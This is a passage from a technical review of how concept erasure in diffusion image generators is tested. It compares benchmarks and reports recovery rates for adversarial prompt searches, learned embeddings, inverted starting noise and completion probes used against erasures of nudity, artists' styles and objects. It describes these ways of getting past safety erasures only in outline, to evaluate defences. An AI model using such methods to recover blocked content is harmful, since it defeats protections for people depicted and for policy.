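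EMMA's name prompts are also less detailed than the prompts people write when they want a good picture. For *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) had a language model list attributes of each concept and then write about 10,000 varied prompts from them. Their 33 concepts include ten celebrities and three kinds of unsafe content. They also translated 1,000 prompts per concept into each of five languages, because developers usually specify the concept to erase in English. Translation matters more for "nudity" than for a celebrity, whose name is usually the same in Spanish. None of the seven methods they compared did best on every measure.

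### Broader terms, narrower terms and attributes

A developer who erases "vehicle" presumably also wants to erase cars and buses. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built the Side Effect Evaluation (SEE) benchmark to test whether this happens, and describe it in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. SEE sorts the same 79 objects as EMMA into 11 broader classes, such as "vehicle", "food" and "furniture". Each prompt names an object and can include its size, colour and material. Each attribute has three possible values or can be left out, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in all, from "car" to "small red wooden car".

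SEE defines success by sets. The erase set contains the target and everything beneath it in the hierarchy, so erasing "car" should also remove "red car". The preserve set is everything else. Saha and colleagues applied UCE, RECE, MACE, ESD, AdvUnlearn and SPM, a method that adds small adapters to the model, and generated four images per prompt. With CLIP as the detector, the results were:

| Model | Erase set still drawn (%) | Preserve set still drawn (%) |
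|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.7 | 92.2 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 |

Three vision-language models gave similar figures. The more a prompt differed from the erased concept's name alone, the more often the concept appeared. In one printed example, every method suppressed "bird" but still produced a red bird.

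Broader classes were far harder to erase. After the edit to remove "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles still produced a vehicle in 91.6% to 95.4% of images, compared with 95.7% in the unedited model. In seven of the 11 classes, every method left the rate above 80%. (The paper's text gives the number as eight in one place and six in another, but its table shows seven.) The rates for kitchen items and indoor objects fell furthest, to roughly 60%.

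How serious this is depends on what the developer expected. UCE changes the output for the words it is given, so erasing "vehicle" won't necessarily affect "bicycle". A developer can list the narrower terms too, but this doesn't always work. When Saha and colleagues erased all 63 variants of "couch" together, the models still generated couches. Erasing the variants one after another worked better.

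SEE also reveals a side effect that no detector for the target would catch. Given a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird, a model with "bench" erased may leave out the bench and draw a wooden bird. The unedited model gave the attribute to the wrong object in 35.0% of images, and erasure raised this to between 52.1% (UCE) and 61.1% (SPM). Perhaps the adjective attaches to whatever object is left when its own noun no longer produces one. This damages the rest of the picture, but it doesn't mean that the bench survived.

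One weakness of the benchmark is that it includes prompts few people would write, such as a request for a small red rubber zebra. Another is that the unedited model drew forks, beds and toasters, which Saha and colleagues call the easiest objects to erase, in under 40% of images, compared with over 95% for cars and couches. These objects therefore seem easy to erase partly because the model often failed to draw them even before the edit.

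The preserve figures are harder to explain. EMMA uses the same objects and version of Stable Diffusion as SEE, but reports that a UCE model still drew other, randomly chosen objects 93.4% of the time, compared with 66.9% in SEE. SEE's more elaborate prompts and different detectors may account for some of the gap. SEE will remain better evidence that damage exists than of how large it is until someone runs both sets of prompts through the same edited models.

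### Damage to similar concepts

Researchers usually check whether a model can still generate other concepts by prompting it with captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and computing an overall quality score for the images. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out that most things in COCO have little to do with the erased concept, so these scores barely reflect damage to closely related concepts.

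EMMA compares how well models draw randomly chosen objects and objects similar to the erased one. After erasure with MACE, the model drew the random objects 91.6% of the time and the similar ones 79.4% of the time. For ESD the figures were 87.8% and 74.6%, while the base model scored about 94% on both. After Wei and colleagues erased "apple", several models responded to "orange" with orange-coloured pictures that lacked the features of the fruit. The effect was largest for artists. After ESD erased one artist, the model reproduced other randomly chosen artists in 31.3% of images, down from 67.5%.

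Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built EraseBench around such relationships. It has more than 100 concepts, grouped by how they relate to the erased one. Some look alike (cat and tiger), some are artists with similar styles, some belong to the same broader category (goldfish and guppy), and some are pairs that people mention together (sun and moon). For every erased concept there are paraphrases, which should disappear too, and similar concepts, which should stay. Each concept has at least ten prompts, with ten images per prompt. For the objects that look alike, CLIP recognised the requested concept this often:

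| Model | Erased concept (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Similar concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 |

UCE preserved neighbouring concepts but also left much of the target. The other methods removed more of the target but lowered the neighbours' recognition rate by roughly a fifth on average. The damage varied by method and concept. After Receler erased "cat", CLIP recognised a tiger in 27% of the images that should have shown one, down from 100%. With AdvUnlearn, the rate was 99%. Houses and hot-air balloons stayed at 100% for every method, so a retention test using only such concepts would have shown no damage.

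With three of the five methods, CLIP recognised a seal more often after "seal" was erased (67% to 74%) than before (53%), which points to a problem with the word or the classifier.

People also noticed the damage. Eleven participants compared pairs of images of concepts that erasure should have left intact, one from the original model and one from a UCE model. They tended to prefer the original model's images, which they found better in quality and less distorted. Nine other participants judged AdvUnlearn in the same way, with similar results.

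Telling an erasure method which neighbouring concepts to protect can reduce the damage to them but weaken the erasure. Amara and colleagues erased "cat" while adding tiger, panther and other similar animals to the list of concepts to retain. The neighbours improved, though some distortions remained. But as the list grew, the cat gradually came back, which they call leakage. They show sample images but report no rates, so the test establishes that the trade-off can occur but not how steep it is.

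EMMA and EraseBench choose the similar concepts in advance, so they can miss damage to concepts that nobody expected to be related. SEE avoids this by testing everything outside the erase set, though only for objects. In *I-CARE*, Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026) propose a general method along the same lines. They erase each concept in a set separately, then generate every other concept in the set to check for damage, which they call "interference". In one of their examples, erasing George W. Bush damaged the model's images of Tony Blair but not those of Arnold Schwarzenegger.

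EMMA also tests for changes in how the model draws people in general. It measures whether images of "a person" are closer to images of men than of women, and closer to images of White people than of Black or Asian people. Wei and colleagues write that ESD consistently increased both gender and ethnic bias. Their main table supports this for gender, but ESD's ethnicity scores there are equal to or below the base model's in every domain.

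### When a lookalike counts as a failure

An image can match every word of a description without showing the erased concept. Whether such an image means the erasure failed depends on what the developer was trying to remove. Moon and colleagues note that "concept" has no standard definition, and they leave objects out of their benchmark because a target like "car" is too general to be a realistic erasure request.

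The test for an erased celebrity is whether viewers would recognise the person, so the erasure has worked if a description of a famous singer produces an unknown woman with a microphone. The judges should see the picture without the prompt, because people who have just read the description are more likely to see the person it describes.

Tests of erased objects need to define which things count as the object. EraseBench treats a British shorthair as a cat, which the model should no longer generate, and a lynx as a neighbouring concept that it should preserve. That is reasonable enough, but the benchmark also lists "latte" as a concept to erase and "cappuccino" as one to preserve. A picture of milky coffee could therefore be a failed erasure or a successful retention, depending on the prompt, and a detector can't tell which from the image alone. Generic images are easier to score. In EMMA,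 UCE redirects "cat" to "animal", so an indistinct furry animal is the intended result. It should count as a failure only if a judge who is free to answer "none of these" still answers "cat".

Styles are the hardest case, because the description may supply what the edit removed. EraseBench paraphrases Van Gogh by describing thick lines and swirling brushstrokes. A model that had lost Van Gogh entirely but could still paint swirls might well produce an image that a classifier labels "Van Gogh". The same problem arises with any object described part by part. Running the same description on a model that never learned the concept, as a negative control, would show how much the words contribute on their own. EMMA, SEE and EraseBench compare erased models only with the original, so they can't separate the effect of the description from that of information about the concept that remains in the model.

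Nudity involves no particular identity that an image must match, and any image that breaks the policy is a failure, however innocent the prompt was. The disagreement is over which related concepts the model should still be able to generate. EraseBench lists the Venus de Milo as one that should survive the erasure of nudity, but a stricter company might not accept that. The benchmark gives no separate result for nudity because it reports explicit concepts only as group scores, and the group that includes nudity also includes guns, bikinis and fights.

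### What a fixed list of prompts can establish

If a model still draws a cat for the prompt "kitten" after "cat" has been erased, it has done so without an adversarial attack. The tester supplied one ordinary word, and the rest came from the model's weights. Provided that the detector correctly identified the cat, this is about the clearest possible evidence that the erasure failed, and it applies equally to hosted services and downloaded models.

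A low rate is much weaker evidence of safety. These benchmarks fix their prompts before anyone sees an image, and they report averages. A person who wants the concept will drop the prompts that fail and reuse the one that works, so the best prompt matters more to them than the average one. They can also simply try again. MACE's rate for named objects was 1.4%, and if that held for a given object and each attempt were independent, someone who generated 50 images would have about an even chance of getting it at least once. (Some of that 1.4% may be false alarms, which would lower the odds.)

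Publishing the prompts also lets a developer add "kitten" and "tabby" to the list of terms to erase. The score then improves, but phrasings outside the benchmark may produce cats as often as before.

An erasure method that resists adversarial prompts can still fail on ordinary ones. Amara and colleagues tested a model from which "cat" had been erased with AdvUnlearn, a method that trains on adversarial prompts. They found a cat in 19% of images when the prompt used the word "cat", but CLIP detected a kitten in 87% of images when it used "kitten".

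## Tests that search for a working input

In a search test, a program adjusts an input to suit one particular model, rather than giving every model the same fixed list of prompts. It keeps adjusting the input until the model generates the erased concept or the tester gives up. The input can be the text of the prompt, a vector that stands in for a word, or the starting noise.

| Search | What the tester needs | Question it answers |
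|---|---|---|
| Prompt search | The erased model's weights, or in some versions only a text encoder | Can any text still bring the concept back? |
| Learned embedding | The weights and some pictures of the concept | Can any vector do so, even one that matches no word? |
| Latent inversion | The weights and a picture of the concept | Would the model draw this picture from a plausible sample of starting noise? |

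### Prompts, embeddings and starting noise

A prompt search produces text that anyone can type, though it may read as nonsense. Kim and Qi divide these searches by whether they need access to the diffusion model itself. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk need it because they use the erased model's noise predictions to guide changes to the prompt. Ring-A-Bell instead compares the embeddings of prompts with and without the concept to estimate what the concept contributes, then looks for text that contributes the same thing. Kim and Qi note that real attackers rarely have access to the model's internals, but they consider searches that use it essential for stress-testing erasure methods.

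That access can change the result completely. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports how often an erased object stayed absent from the images. For the method it proposes, UnlearnDiffAtk cut that rate from 94.9% to 49.7%, while Ring-A-Bell cut it only from 93.6% to 92.8%. A developer who ran only Ring-A-Bell would have thought the erasure almost immune to searching. (The researchers had to adapt Ring-A-Bell to these objects, which may have weakened it.)

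Learned embeddings come from Textual Inversion, a technique for giving a model a new word. A user supplies a few photographs of, say, their dog, and a program searches for an embedding vector that makes the model draw that dog, without changing any weights. In an erasure test, the photographs show the erased concept. This search covers far more possible inputs than a search over text, because the vector can lie anywhere in the embedding space, while words occupy only scattered points.

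The vectors can be quite unlike the embedding of the concept's name. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024) fitted 50 embeddings to Van Gogh's style and found that their cosine similarity to the embedding of his name centred on zero, as expected of unrelated vectors. An edit that disables the name may therefore leave other embeddings that still produce the concept.

Several different inputs can also produce the same erased concept. *SuMa* (2025) describes repeatedly fitting a vector, removing what it had captured, and fitting another. In the first four rounds, the vectors still carried significant information about every concept. By the fifth, the people, the golf ball and Van Gogh's style had apparently gone, but other concepts still appeared.

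Latent inversion estimates the starting noise behind a finished picture. If the erased model turns that noise back into the picture, it can still produce the picture in principle. The tester also has to measure how likely the noise is, because a user might never get it by chance.

### Seven early methods

In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested the seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion that they knew of by September 2023. Five change the model's weights: ESD, UCE, Concept Ablation, Forget-Me-Not and Selective Amnesia. The other two, Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion, steer the model while it runs.

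Their imagined attacker has the weights, knows which erasure method the developer used, and can find pictures of the concept with an image search, but can't retrain the model. They suspected that the methods only filter inputs, blocking the concept's name while the model can still draw the concept. Averaged over the seven methods, their results were:

| Target | Base model | Erased models, ordinary prompts | Erased models, learned embedding |
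|---|---|---|---|
| Ten objects, classifier accuracy | 77.9% | 9.89% | 57.94% |
| Two film stars, classifier accuracy | 90.9% | 8.15% | 67.13% |
| Exposed body parts, average count | 99.75 | 26.2 | 170.93 |

When prompts named the erased object, the methods that change the weights produced it in 10.6% of images or fewer on average, compared with 28.6% for Negative Prompt and 23.0% for Safe Latent Diffusion. Learned embeddings then undid much of the erasure. For French horns, UCE's rate rose from 0.4% to 99.4%. Forget-Me-Not was an exception for some objects and still produced no churches or English springers. Pham and colleagues note that the models that resisted their search can also produce poor images when the prompt is unrelated to the erased concept.

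The 67.13% figure for film stars comes from the paper's text, but the results for the individual methods average 65.6%. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion. For artists' styles, 50 people rated on a five-point scale how well an image matched an artist's real work. The average rating rose from 1.31 to 3.7 with learned embeddings.

The body-part figures are harder to interpret. The erased models' count with learned embeddings is well above the base model's, but this doesn't show that they retained more of the concept, because the prompts differed. The base model's images came from the plain I2P prompts, few of which lead to nudity, whereas the testers added the learned vector to every prompt for the erased models. The unit is also unclear. A single model's count of body parts can't be fractional, so the figure of 99.75 is presumably an average over NudeNet's categories.

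Ordinary Textual Inversion failed against Negative Prompt and had similar problems with Safe Latent Diffusion until Pham and colleagues adapted the search to each method. A low score from an off-the-shelf search may therefore mean only that the search was not adapted to the defence.

### Methods trained against adversarial inputs

RECE, Receler, AdvUnlearn, STEREO and AEGIS all look for adversarial inputs during erasure, so they should resist searches better than the 2023 methods. Li and colleagues, who developed AEGIS, tested all five on nudity with three prompt searches. The first three columns give the attack success rate in percent. FID measures how much a model's images differ overall from real photographs; lower is better.

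| Model | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100 | 100 | 83.1 | 16.7 |
| ESD | 87.9 | 73.2 | 69.7 | 18.2 |
| RECE | 87.3 | 72.5 | 13.4 | 17.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 80.1 | 64.8 | 59.9 | 19.3 |
| Receler | 65.5 | 64.8 | 20.4 | 17.3 |
| STEREO | 45.8 | 14.1 | 7.0 | 18.3 |
| AEGIS | 12.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 17.4 |

RECE is hardly better than ESD against the two searches that use the model's weights, but much better against Ring-A-Bell. The table probably understates AdvUnlearn's robustness, because Li and colleagues applied every method to the U-Net to keep the comparison even, whereas AdvUnlearn's developers got their most robust result by editing the text encoder.

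AEGIS did best in a test by its own developers, but its lead shrinks in other settings. P4D succeeded against it in 36% of attempts to generate Van Gogh's style and 28% of attempts to generate churches. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity in 26.8% of attempts, about three times the rate on version 1.4.

An erasure method can also score well by damaging the model. Ring-A-Bell recovered no churches after an edit with another method, Scissorhands, but the edited model's FID was 68.0.

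Lu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in tests with learned embeddings. The recovery rate was 6.3% for STEREO and 71.2% for UCE, but a classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only 52.8% of the STEREO model's images, compared with 75.0% for UCE. RECE, which resisted prompt search in the same study, still had a recovery rate of 58.2% with learned embeddings. Gradient ascent, which directly trains the model to make the concept less likely, had the lowest rate, 0.6%, but did about as much damage to unrelated concepts as STEREO.

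### Likely starting noise for erased pictures

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, applied latent inversion to models covering 42 of the 54 combinations of nine erasure methods and six concepts. They reasoned that a model that has lost a concept shouldn't be able to generate it well from any likely starting noise.

Stable Diffusion's starting noise is a set of 16,384 random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how unlikely a particular sample is. For fresh noise, it is nearly always close to 23,300, with a standard deviation of about 90. A sample made up entirely of zeros has the lowest NLL of all, yet the model draws poorly from it because it almost never saw such noise in training. What matters is therefore how far a sample's NLL is from the typical range. Rusanovsky and colleagues express this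 as a relative distance:

d(E, R) = EMD(NLL of E, NLL of fresh noise) / EMD(NLL of R, NLL of fresh noise)

E is the noise recovered from pictures of the erased concept, and R is the noise recovered from ordinary COCO photographs. EMD, the earth mover's distance, measures how far one would have to shift one set of values to match the other. At d = 1, the erased pictures' noise is as close to normal as that of ordinary photographs, and at d = 2 it is twice as far away. Successful erasure should give a high value, and the paper illustrates it with an invented example of 43. The measured values were much lower:

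| Concept | Erased models | Unedited model |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 0.54–1.45 | 1.37 |
| Van Gogh's style | 1.18–1.77 | 1.76 |
| Church | 1.78–2.17 | 2.06 |
| Garbage truck | 1.05–1.98 | 1.98 |
| Parachute | 1.77–2.43 | 2.17 |
| Tench (a fish) | 0.42–1.03 | 0.52 |

The highest value, for parachutes after ESD, is 2.43 here and 2.49 in the paper's text. The models also reproduced the pictures closely, and a detector found the concept in 76% to 100% of the reconstructions. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the methods haven't truly erased the concepts, because pictures of them still have likely starting noise.

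The unedited model's score falls within the erased models' range for every concept. Rusanovsky and colleagues take this as a sign that erasure changed little in the noise space, but it could also mean the measure barely responds to whether a model retains the concept. The tench results support the second reading. According to the paper, a value below 1 suggests a problem with the model, yet the unedited model scores 0.52 for tench, so the value must depend partly on the pictures.

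In a second experiment, they looked for at least ten different noise samples that would produce each of five pictures per concept, starting each search from an unrelated photograph. The searches succeeded, and the samples were far apart, so blocking one would leave the others. Here ESD did raise the relative distance somewhat, to 4.47 for churches, compared with 2.94 for the unedited model.

*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) offers cleaner evidence that starting noise likely to be drawn can still produce an erased concept, because it involves no fitting. It sampled noise in the ordinary way and found that a prompt that looks safe on the first try can produce the concept on another. The tester supplies no picture, so the concept can't have come from one.

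### Whether the search supplies the concept

If a search starts from pictures of churches, those pictures supply information about churches, so the generated church may depend more on them than on the model's weights. This objection is hard to dismiss for learned embeddings, because Textual Inversion is meant to make a model draw things it has no word for.

The objection is weaker when the input can store less information. A short piece of text can't hold much. A learned embedding can hold more, but one vector has to work with many samples of starting noise, so it is better suited to general features than to the layout of a particular picture. In latent inversion, the noise contains 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture that Stable Diffusion works on. In principle, the noise could encode the entire picture, and the model would only be decoding it.

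Rusanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that inversion may seem too powerful for this purpose. To check, they cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them, and had a model with "church" erased invert and regenerate the scrambled picture. When they put the squares back in order, CLIP's similarity score for "church" was only 10% lower than for the original, although a classifier's score fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001. So the model could partly reproduce even a picture unlike anything it would normally generate.

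Their defence is that the scrambled picture did worse on both of their measures. Its noise had an NLL of 23,890, more than six standard deviations from the typical value, while the noise for the intact church had an NLL of 23,050, less than three away. Its reconstruction was also much less accurate, at 15 decibels against 26 for the church (higher is better).

This is evidence that the analysis can distinguish a natural picture from a scrambled one. But the model could do that after general training on photographs, even if none of them showed a church. The useful comparison would be a normal-looking picture of something the model had never been trained on. The check also used only one picture.

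*TINA+* (2026) gives a stronger reason for doubt, reporting that a technique called null-text inversion can produce recognisable, target-like images even on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so the likeness must come from the search. Rusanovsky and colleagues used a different technique for their main results but confirmed their findings on nudity with null-text inversion, and that confirmation is now doubtful. *TINA+* concludes that regenerating a picture isn't enough evidence by itself, so it looks for starting noise that leads to the concept by a path consistent with normal generation.

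Pham and colleagues anticipated the objection and tried Textual Inversion on things a model had not learned. They fitted embeddings to four film characters on unedited Stable Diffusion. Sonic and Miles Morales appear many times in the web collection LAION-5B, while Gwen Stacy appears only a few times, and a search found no pictures of Spider-Man 2099. The images of Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099 were much worse than those of the other two. They also trained two small models on handwritten digits, one of them without zeros. That model drew zeros less well from a learned embedding than the other did.

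These are the right experiments, but the paper shows only sample images from them, with no success rates to compare with the 57.94% for objects. Results described as "worse" could still be good enough for a detector. A superhero with a particular costume may also be harder to build from familiar parts than a garbage truck.

The other evidence in the study is ambiguous. Embeddings fitted on an erased model also worked on the unedited one. Pham and colleagues take this as a sign that erasure only moves the concept elsewhere in the embedding space, but a vector that described the concept through features common to both models would transfer just as well. People also rated images made with learned embeddings as closer to the artists' styles than images the base model made from the artists' names. The reference pictures may have added information about the style, or the name may be a poor prompt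 for it.

The low recovery rates for some models give some support to learned embeddings as a test. If the reference pictures were enough on their own to produce the concept, the search should also have worked on Lu and colleagues' gradient-ascent model, where it succeeded only 0.6% of the time. However, that model was also bad at unrelated concepts, so it may have been unable to draw what the vector described.

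The distinction matters for the claim that erasure left the concept in the weights, but it matters less to a developer worried about misuse. If a learned embedding produces a recognisable actor, someone with the weights and a few photographs can make pictures of that actor, wherever the likeness came from.

### What a negative control would settle

A negative control would replace much of this argument with a measurement. If the reference pictures, number of attempts and detector stay the same, the success rate on a model that never learned the concept shows how much the search achieves by itself. A rough estimate of how much of the base model's ability survived erasure is then:

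surviving share = (erased − control) / (base − control)

where each term is the success rate of the same search on that model. Suppose, in an invented example, that a learned embedding succeeds 80% of the time on the base model and 58% on the erased model. If the control's rate is 5%, the surviving share is 53/75, or about 71%. If the control's rate is 50%, it is 8/30, or about 27%. And if the control also reaches 58%, the search has given no evidence that anything survived.

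The control also limits what one can reasonably demand of an erasure method. A model trained on images of lorries and rubbish bins, but never of garbage trucks, might still draw a garbage truck from a good enough vector. An erasure method that leaves lorries and bins intact should not have to block garbage trucks more reliably than that model does.

An ideal control would have the same design and training data as the base model, minus the concept. Training one on the scale of Stable Diffusion is expensive, and the filtering has to be thorough. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is a possible control for nudity because its developers filtered explicit images out of the training data, but Li and colleagues found that UnlearnDiffAtk produced nudity from the unedited model in 97.2% of attempts. This result doesn't show whether the filter missed many explicit images or the search can produce nudity from what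 the model learned about bodies from other images.

Controls of this kind are rare. Pham and colleagues tested unlearned concepts but published no rates. The random network in *TINA+* is a useful minimal control, but it can't draw anything, so a search that fails on it might still succeed on a capable model that lacks only the concept. Rusanovsky and colleagues used only one scrambled picture. Lu and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, compare erased models only with the unedited model in their main results. That comparison shows whether a search works, but not whether it would also succeed on a model that lacks the concept.

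Other controls require fewer resources. Researchers can train small models with and without one class of object, as Pham and colleagues did with digits, and report the search's success rate on each. They can also run the search on products or fictional characters that first appeared after the training data was collected. For tests of erased celebrities, they could fit embeddings to photographs of consenting volunteers whose faces are not online, and ask judges whether the volunteers are recognisable in the generated images.

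## Experiments that try several access paths on the same model

If one paper reports that prompt search failed to recover an erased concept from one model, and another reports that learned embeddings succeeded on a different model, the difference could come from the models or the tests. To find out which, testers have to run several probes on the same erased models, with the same concepts and the same detector. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) did this for ESD, UCE and Receler in *M-ErasureBench* (presented at WACV 2026). Lu and colleagues tried a wider range of probes on seven erasure methods.

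### Prompts, embeddings and inverted noise

Weng and colleagues erased ten classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. They put each class name into five plain prompt templates and generated 30 images per template, or 150 per class. They counted the images in which GroundingDINO, the open-vocabulary detector, found the class.

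The other two paths need reference pictures, which the testers generated with the unedited model from the same prompts. They fitted a separate embedding to each picture, and they inverted each picture to find its starting noise. They did this on the erased model in the white-box version, and on unedited Stable Diffusion in the black-box version, where they then used the results in the erased model. "Black-box" is meant loosely here, because the tester must be able to give the erased model an embedding or starting noise, which a hosted prompt box doesn't allow.

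The table gives the percentage of images in which the detector found the erased class. The unedited model scored 96.1% on plain prompts.

| Access path | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt (Ring-A-Bell) | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned embedding, white-box | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Learned embedding, black-box | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Learned embedding, black-box, fitted to noisy pictures | 74.0 | 54.2 | 15.1 |
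| Inverted noise, white-box, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Inverted noise, white-box, class name as prompt | 57.5 | 91.2 | 59.7 |
| Inverted noise, black-box, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Inverted noise, black-box, class name as prompt | 39.5 | 34.7 | 28.0 |

Receler trains against adversarial prompts and appears very robust when tested with text alone, where Ring-A-Bell did no better than the plain class name. But white-box embeddings brought the class back in 56.0% of Receler's images, and white-box inverted noise did so in 94.4%.

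Receler's averages also combine classes with very different results. White-box embeddings raised the rate for dogs from 2.0% to 92.0%, but for birds only from 2.7% to 18.0%. Automobiles appeared in half the images even with plain prompts, and excluding that class would lower Receler's plain-prompt average to about 11%. Weng and colleagues suggest that automobiles are hard to erase because they vary so much. GroundingDINO may also count vans or trucks as automobiles, and the benchmark includes no false-alarm rate that would rule this out.

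Embeddings fitted on the unedited model transfer less well. To strengthen them, Weng and colleagues added a little random noise to the reference pictures before fitting. They reason that the noise moves the vector away from the concept's usual embedding, where the edit is most likely to block it. This raised ESD's rate from 41.2% to 74.0% but made little difference to Receler, so access to the erased model's weights seems to matter much more for attacking Receler than for attacking ESD.

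### What comes back from inverted noise

The white-box results for inverted noise with an empty prompt are nearly identical across the three erasure methods and close to the 96.1% scored by the reference pictures. Inversion returned almost every picture with its object intact. Weng and colleagues report neither a rate for the unedited model on this path nor a negative control, so it remains unclear whether the probe reveals a concept the model still holds or supplies the concept itself.

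Adding words to the prompt lowers the rates, but not always because of the erasure. With "object" as the prompt, UCE's white-box rate dropped from 94.9% to 47.9%, although nobody had erased the word "object". Guidance amplifies the effect of any prompt at every step, which can pull the image away from the picture the tester inverted. The class name lowered UCE's rate only to 91.2%, possibly because UCE had left the name with about as much effect as an empty prompt, so it hardly disturbed the reconstruction.

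The black-box version with an empty prompt is more informative about the edits. The noise comes from the unedited model and no words are involved, so an edit that changes only how the model handles words should leave the picture as it was. UCE fits this description almost exactly, keeping the class in 95.2% of images, compared with 79.0% for Receler and only 57.3% for ESD. ESD is therefore the strongest of the three methods here, although it is the weakest against prompts and white-box embeddings.

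That does not mean ESD had destroyed more of the concept, because the class returned in 89.9% of ESD's images when Weng and colleagues repeated the test with noise inverted on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a slightly different model. Receler's rate also rose, to 90.5%. The researchers explain that noise from another model falls outside the region where the erased model learned to suppress the concept. They describe the increase as consistent across methods, but UCE's rate fell from 95.2% to 78.1%. ESD's result is also hard to interpret because they don't specify which of its two variants they used.

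The same team proposes a repair called IRECE, which is applied during image generation. At one step, IRECE uses the cross-attention layers to locate the region of the unfinished picture that matches the concept's name and replaces it with fresh noise, which the erased model then fills in again. In the white-box test with an empty prompt, IRECE cut the rate to 35.1% for ESD, 42.2% for Receler and 54.5% for UCE.

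Those remaining rates mean that the erased models often redrew the object from its surroundings alone, after the program had removed at least part of it. However, anyone with white-box access can easily remove the IRECE defence, and the test assumes a tester who has that access but leaves the defence on.

### Seven methods and a wider set of probes

Lu and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove ten objects and three artists' styles, one at a time. Besides UCE, RECE, STEREO and both variants of ESD, they tested gradient ascent and Task Vector. The latter first trains the model to draw the concept more readily and then shifts the weights in the opposite direction. The testers used learned embeddings and the prompt search UnlearnDiffAtk, and added several probes that involve no search for a special prompt:

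- In completion, the base model carries out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model does the rest.
- In the added-noise probe, the program puts some random noise back after every step, so that the unfinished picture wanders more widely than usual.
- In classifier guidance, which only the published version of the paper includes, a small classifier estimates from the unfinished picture whether it contains the concept. At each step Lu and colleagues nudge the picture in the direction that raises this estimate.
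- In inpainting, the tester covers the middle of a picture of the concept, and the erased model fills the gap.

The next table shows the percentage of cases in which a classifier then found the concept. The methods are listed from the lowest to the highest rate under learned embeddings. The two rows for classifier guidance come from a summary of the published paper on the website Paper Notes. The summary omits ESD-u, but its accuracy figures for the other probes agree with the preprint.

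| Probe | Gradient ascent | Task Vector | STEREO | ESD-u | RECE | ESD-x | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept's name | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Adversarial prompt | 6.5 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 16.6 | 7.2 | 21.0 | 26.8 |
| Learned embedding | 0.6 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 31.8 | 58.2 | 65.9 | 71.2 |
| Completion after 5 steps | 1.1 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 32.5 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 42.7 |
| Completion after 10 steps | 3.2 | 6.1 | 21.2 | 36.9 | 45.4 | 54.8 | 62.1 |
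| Added noise | 2.7 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 27.7 | 13.0 | 30.7 | 21.9 |
| Classifier guidance | 3.7 | 30.2 | 5.8 | – | 33.3 | 47.8 | 45.6 |
| Classifier guidance and added noise | 4.1 | 35.1 | 20.3 | – | 36.7 | 73.3 | 75.6 |

RECE's results depend heavily on the access path tested. Against adversarial prompts its rate is 7.2%, about the same as gradient ascent's, and it does far less damage to other concepts, so by that test it has the best trade-off in the table. With learned embeddings, its rate is 58.2%, not far below UCE's. A prompt search can only combine existing words, and RECE's repeated rounds of editing may have blocked the combinations that produce the concept without blocking other vectors that do.

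Even the good result on prompts may hold only for this set of concepts, since UnlearnDiffAtk usually succeeded when Li and colleagues ran it on a RECE model with nudity erased.

STEREO resisted both searches and the added noise, but it was weaker when it took over a picture that the base model had started. Its rate was only 3.2% when it took over after five steps, and 21.2% after ten. Some rise is expected for any method, because the base model contributes more of the concept the longer it works on a picture. Gradient ascent, however, reached only 3.2% when it took over after ten steps. The two models are about equally bad at drawing unrelated concepts, so general damage can't easily explain the gap. STEREO seems to have kept some ability to finish a picture of the concept, even though it could not start one.

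Learned embeddings and both versions of completion rank the seven methods in exactly the same order. This is some reassurance about learned embeddings, because completion involves no fitting. It also means the two probes are less independent than they look. Both give the model information about the concept and favor models that are still good at generating images in general.

These rates can't be compared directly with those in *M-ErasureBench*. UCE's rate there is 18.5% for plain prompts and 90.4% for white-box embeddings, versus 4.4% and 71.2% here. The two studies tested different concepts and used different detectors, and Lu and colleagues count an object only if it is the classifier's top prediction. Weng and colleagues also fitted each embedding to a single picture, while Lu and colleagues used 100 pictures per concept, so their embeddings can capture less detail from any one picture.

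It is also unclear which classifier Lu and colleagues used. Their main text describes an ImageNet classifier, but their appendix describes a ResNet-50 trained on Imagenette, which would have a much higher accuracy by chance. Rates as low as 0.6% fit the ImageNet classifier better.

### How far added noise can be trusted

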